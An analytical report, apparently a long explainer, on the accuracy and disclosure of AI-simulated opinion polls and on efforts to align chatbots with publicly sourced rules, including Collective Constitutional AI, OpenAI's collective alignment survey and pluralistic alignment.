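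Real polls can also be badly wrong. *All polls are models now* (Morris, 2026) lists some large misses from that summer's primaries. The final polling average for a Wisconsin primary had Francesca Hong ahead by 20 points, but she lost by about 1. In Minnesota's Democratic Senate primary, one pollster's last poll had Angie Craig ahead by 2 points, but Peggy Flanagan won by 19.6. Primaries are hard to predict partly because the candidates belong to the same party. They should be hard for simulated voters too, since simulated answers depend more on party than on any other detail. The Senate test avoided this difficulty because most of its races had a Democrat and a Republican.

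Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when simulated ones do badly. G. Elliott Morris, one of the report's three authors, is also connected with FiftyPlusOne, a polling-average site that refuses to collect simulated polls. These interests are a reason for caution, especially because Verasight both built and judged the simulation. But it fixed the forecasts in advance, and the votes provided an outside check. It also used a recent model and a more elaborate set of personas than most academic studies. Aaru or Simile may have better systems, which they could show by publishing forecasts before the next election.

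Verasight also compared its simulated voters with a survey of real ones, the CNN Voter Poll. The simulation usually got the direction of the differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but made them too small. Pew had found differences that were too large. The way researchers collect the answers might explain this discrepancy. Verasight averaged probabilities, and a model whose predictions are uncertain for everyone gives probabilities near 50%. If two groups split 60/40 and 40/60, such a model might estimate 55% and 45%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 10. Recording only each persona's most likely answer would instead widen the gap to 100 points.

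### Familiar questions and new ones

Companies that sell simulated respondents often support their claims by comparing simulated answers with published polls. StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* reports an average error of 3.3 points for the company's digital twins against results from Pew, Gallup and Nielsen, and puts the error of ordinary opt-in panels at 5 to 6 points. StatSocial attributes the twins' accuracy to real data about each person's behaviour.

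A simpler possible explanation is that the model's training data may already include the result it is supposed to estimate. Pollsters publish their results, news sites repeat them, and developers train language models on that text. Even if the result itself is missing, a close substitute is often available. If 41% of people approved of the president last month, 41% is a good guess for this month. A program that only repeated the last published figure would often be within a couple of points, without using any personas.

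Verasight's other tests show how much more accurate simulated polls are on familiar questions. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports on twins made with a system called THESEUS. They came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people wanted to vote for in Congress, but they were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

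Verasight tried to improve these results with newer models, combinations of models and live news, but none of these helped, and some made the answers worse. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. With real people, the same increase would cut the margin of error by about two-thirds, from 4.4 points to 1.4. This is evidence against the argument in Heartland Forward's summary that simulating thousands of people gives a more accurate picture. The errors were larger within the parties, at 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, because the twins' answers were too close to an even split in both groups.

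Verasight found the same pattern in its first test in 2025. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris reported average errors of 4 to 23 points depending on the model, and larger errors on questions outside the models' training data. A follow-up, *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, reported an error of about 4 points for frequently asked and highly polarised questions, such as Trump's approval rating, but found that models were bad at predicting opinions on less familiar subjects.

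Simulated polls can miss some answers almost entirely. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Verasight looked at questions that let people choose several options and found options that more than 5% of people selected but the model selected less than 1% of the time. A company or campaign relying on a simulated poll would overlook those people. This is a simpler version of the problem behind the respondent coverage gap, which concerns whole sets of opinions instead of single answers.

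Bang and colleagues' best forecasts were worth more human respondents on polls conducted after the models' training than on older questions. That seems to conflict with Verasight's findings, but recent polls often repeat old questions or ask about familiar disputes. A model can do well on this month's question about abortion because opinion on abortion changes slowly. That success is weak evidence that it can predict opinion on a proposal nobody has polled before.

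This limits what any past success can show. A buyer of simulated polls will usually want answers to questions that nobody has asked, since the answers to the others are already public. The relevant test is therefore whether the company can answer new questions on similar subjects before a survey of real people begins. A buyer could run this test fairly cheaply by adding a few questions to an existing survey. The buyer would have some reason to trust the company's next simulated answers if these were off by 2 points on average, but not if they were off by 12, even if a sales brochure reported an average error of 3.3 points.

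### What pollsters have to disclose

Professional survey bodies have rules that would help readers recognise a simulated poll. Members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research agree to disclose who funded and conducted a study, the exact wording of the questions, the population, how they recruited the sample, the dates and method of data collection, the sample size and the weighting. ESOMAR, a market research association, and the International Chamber of Commerce also ask for transparency about AI and synthetic data in their international code. These codes bind members, but not a campaign that issues a press release or a news site that quotes it.

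Heartland Forward met part of that standard. It named itself as the client and Aaru as the company that did the work, and it called the method simulation-based. But neither the press release nor the summary of results gives the question wording, the exact number of simulated respondents or the model used to simulate them.

Without the wording of Aaru's question, outsiders cannot tell whether its simulation failed even a simple check against a real survey. In February 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,650 adults, and 86% were confident that their own health care providers gave trustworthy public health information. Aaru's figure for trust in physicians was 52.6%. The 33-point gap could come from an error in the simulation or from a difference between the questions. People are often more positive about their own doctor than about doctors in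 general, and Aaru's simulated respondents may have been choosing from a list of possible messengers.

The sample size that polls usually report is almost irrelevant for a simulated poll, as the test with 5,000 twins showed, and so is a margin of error calculated from it. Readers would learn more from the name and version of the model, the full prompt, the source of the personas, and the results of a recent test on new questions. The version and the prompt matter because changing either can change the result.

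Where the disclosure appears matters too. Heartland Forward put the word "simulation" in a note at the end of its release, while the opening referred to "Americans". Axios added the word to its first story only when it corrected it, and its second story didn't include the word. A sentence such as "In a computer simulation, 88% of respondents called maternal mortality a serious problem" would have been much harder to turn into a statement about 88% of Americans.

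## Chatbots trained on rules written by the public

A developer can try to make a chatbot more representative by asking people how it should behave and training it on their answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, tried this with about 1,000 Americans. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), who describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*, believe it produced the first language model trained on rules gathered from the public.

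The experiment used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles, or constitution. A model picks which of two answers to the same prompt better fits a principle, and the developer trains the chatbot on those choices. The choices replace some of the human rankings used in ordinary human-feedback training, although Anthropic still used human ratings to make its models helpful. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that outsiders can read and dispute a list of principles much more easily than thousands of ratings. CIP saw the written list as a way for the public to take part.

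The participants chose rules of conduct for a chatbot. Nobody asked them about taxes or guns, so the results don't directly measure their opinions on such issues.

### From 1,127 statements to a constitution

The invitation to participants read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). They used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements, and had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. In total, 1,002 people contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

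Staff made choices that affected the result before anyone voted. The sample resembled US adults in age, gender, income and geography, but the recruiting company's tools could not balance it by race. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public. The team wrote 21 example statements to show what a useful one looked like, and based seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution.

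Moderators then cut the statements to 275. Most of their criteria were uncontroversial, such as removing duplicates and nonsense, but they also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. A chatbot that can send emails could follow that rule, so a moderator today might keep it.

The next choice was what counted as agreement. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, one with about two-thirds of them and the other with about a third. Each statement's score was the share of the larger group that agreed multiplied by the share of the smaller group that agreed:

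$$\text{score}=P_A(\text{agree})\times P_B(\text{agree})$$

Suppose 86% of each group agrees with a statement. Its score is $0.86\times0.86$, or 0.74. If 97% of the larger group and 66% of the smaller one agree with another statement, total support is still about 86%, but the score is only 0.64. The cutoff was 0.723, so only the first statement would go into the constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly addresses this, since the larger group could not outvote the smaller one. But it protects only the groups that the software finds. A religious minority making up 3% of each group could not have kept a statement out. The score also depends on the number of groups. If the software had found three groups and 86% of each had agreed, the score would have been $0.86^3$, or 0.64, and the same popular statement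 would have missed the cutoff.

Huang and colleagues chose the cutoff because it let in 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, which made training more likely to work and the two models easier to compare. The choice had little to do with public agreement. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were close to the cutoff. If votes were spread evenly, each statement would have had at most about 140, around 50 of them from the smaller group. A score near the cutoff would then have a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so chance probably decided whether some statements got in.

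Finally, three people merged similar statements, and the team reworded the results as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Merging kept popular ideas from counting several times, whereas Anthropic's own constitution uses the word "harmless" six times. The process did not record which principles people cared about most, and it gave the model no rule for resolving conflicts between them.

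### The public's rules compared with Anthropic's

About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also more often described what the chatbot should do, while Anthropic's focused on what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

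| | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), correct | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K), correct | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores summarise how often raters preferred one model to another. A 22-point lead means raters would choose the model with Anthropic's constitution as more harmless about 53% of the time. The researchers call the models equivalent, which is fair for ability and helpfulness but slightly generous for harmlessness, where the difference was barely statistically significant.

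The public's constitution helped most clearly on a test of social bias, which asks questions with too little information to answer and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The model trained on it showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. But there was only one model per constitution, so it is hard to know how much the results would change in another training run.

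The public's constitution, written by a fairly representative sample of Americans, did not make the model lean towards either political side on OpinionQA, the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues used. Surprisingly, though, it made the model's answers match the opinions of every political group two to three percentage points less well.

Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give an opinion. If so, it was doing roughly what people had asked for, since one of their principles was that it should be "as unbiased and objective as possible". People can hold strong views on abortion and still not want a chatbot to express them. This reluctance may also have helped on the bias test, where refusing to guess is usually the right answer. The model still stated settled facts. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with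 the public's constitution explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its rules. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such models follow any particular principle. Participants may also have agreed so often partly because the statements were abstract. Nearly everyone can support an unbiased chatbot while disagreeing about which answers are biased, and participants did not see example answers or discuss the statements with each other.

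### OpenAI's survey about its Model Spec

OpenAI asked people about specific answers instead. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes its survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All the participants could read English. They each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their rankings.

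To compare these preferences with its existing rules, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The model had already been trained on human preference data, which could have influenced how it applied the rules, so this figure does not exactly measure agreement with the rules themselves. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

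Researchers and a language model separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, and says changes to its highest-level rules were less likely to pass.

One change that did pass concerned political writing. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, the old wording already allowed general persuasive content. The version OpenAI published in October 2025 makes clear that this applies to any politician, party or campaign. The chatbot may write a speech for a candidate, but not a letter designed to win over 32-year-old Black men on abortion.

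LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports substantial support among participants for more tailored political content and for letting consenting adults have erotica. OpenAI rejected the first because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting, and put off the second until it had done more research.

OpenAI's caution about political targeting is reasonable, because someone ranking responses to one prompt has no reason to think about what happens when a campaign sends a million such letters. But this caution also means that the participants advised the company, which kept the final decision. Anthropic's participants had more direct control over the rules, though only for an experimental model.

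OpenAI later published the criteria behind people's preferences. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants rated possible criteria for each response from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which a man has several wives, in rural Senegal. On average, participants gave positive ratings both to leaving out religious commentary unless asked and to including relevant Islamic context.

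No single response can satisfy both criteria. The full dataset keeps such conflicts, but a shorter version includes up to four compatible criteria per prompt. For the Senegal prompt, the shorter version leaves out both. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

The researchers tested the criteria on 982 people, who ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. The criteria therefore predict the group's average preference better than they predict an individual user's.

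### How the choice of raters changes the winner

When raters disagree, the choice of raters also affects which chatbot looks best. Suppose 70% of people in one country prefer chatbot A to chatbot B, while in another country only 40% do. If 80% of the raters come from the first country, A wins with 64% of the votes. If only 20% do, A gets 46% and B wins, even though the chatbots and people's preferences are the same. If a company reports only the winner, readers can't tell whether the result depends on the mix of raters.

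*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) makes such effects visible by linking each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so other researchers can recalculate the results for a different mix of people. It covers 1,500 people from many countries, including samples that match the census in Britain and the United States. They discussed controversial and value-laden subjects with language models, and the researchers gave them no guidelines on what a good response was. Kirk and colleagues used three case studies to argue that developers need to choose carefully whose feedback they collect.

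All of PRISM's participants spoke English. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) have since released a multilingual collection, *Community Alignment Dataset*. Including more languages brings in more people, but a developer still has to decide whether to combine their preferences into one chatbot's answers and, if so, how much weight to give each group.

### Three ways to answer a question about a congestion fee

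Choosing whom to ask does not settle how a representative chatbot should answer when people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three possible aims: presenting the range of reasonable views, adopting a particular view on request, and giving each answer as often as people in a population would give it. These aims lead to different answers about the congestion fee in the first section's invented city, where 40% of adults support the fee, 50% oppose it and 10% are unsure.

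A chatbot that presents the range of reasonable views would explain that the fee could reduce traffic and pollution, that it could hurt low-paid workers with no bus to take, and perhaps that the city should improve its buses first. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.

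The public asked for something similar in its constitution, and company tests of political bias mostly reward it. But the user has to read a longer answer and gets no recommendation. Somebody also has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. If 5% of residents want to ban cars from the centre, a cutoff of 3% includes their view and a cutoff of 10% leaves it out. A very low cutoff risks giving fringe claims the same standing as well-supported ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, but that requires a survey, and models at the time were poor at expressing this kind of certainty. Training a model to cover several views may be the easier part. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one small model that does this, whereas an earlier system needed several models for different communities and another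 to summarise their answers.

A chatbot that adopts a view on request would argue for the fee if a resident asked it to, or discuss the fee from a shopkeeper's point of view. Sorensen and colleagues call this steerable pluralism, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also includes personalisation to one user's values. This can help people prepare for a debate or draft a letter to the council, but those who ask only for their own side don't have to read the other. A request for "a shopkeeper's view" can also produce a stereotype, as many persona prompts do. The developer must still decide which views the chatbot will refuse to adopt and what it should tell someone who hasn't asked for a particular view.

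A chatbot that answers in proportion to the population would support the fee in 40% of conversations, oppose it in 50% and be unsure in 10%. Sorensen and colleagues call this distributional pluralism, and OpinionQA measures it. The model trained on the public's constitution could therefore score worse on OpinionQA while giving people the balance they had asked for.

The developer first has to choose a population. The city's residents are an obvious choice here, but Sorensen and colleagues ask whose distribution a general chatbot such as ChatGPT should match. No single distribution can match groups that disagree. The chatbot would also copy the population's mistakes. If 10% of people believed a false claim about the fee, the chatbot would repeat it in one conversation out of ten unless the developer ruled it out.

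Even with the right population and no false claims, this would be a strange way to talk to one person. The proportions appear only across many conversations, and each user sees just one. A resident who asks once might hear that the fee is a good idea, with no sign that most of the city disagrees or is unsure. Two neighbours who each ask once would get different answers 58% of the time, because the chance of a match is $0.4^2+0.5^2+0.1^2$, or 42%. The difference would not reflect their circumstances or the arguments.

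Proportional answers make more sense when a researcher collects many of them, and Sorensen and colleagues recommend them for simulating populations and trying out surveys. A chatbot that reports the survey's percentages and cites their source would be more useful to a resident who wants to know what the city thinks.
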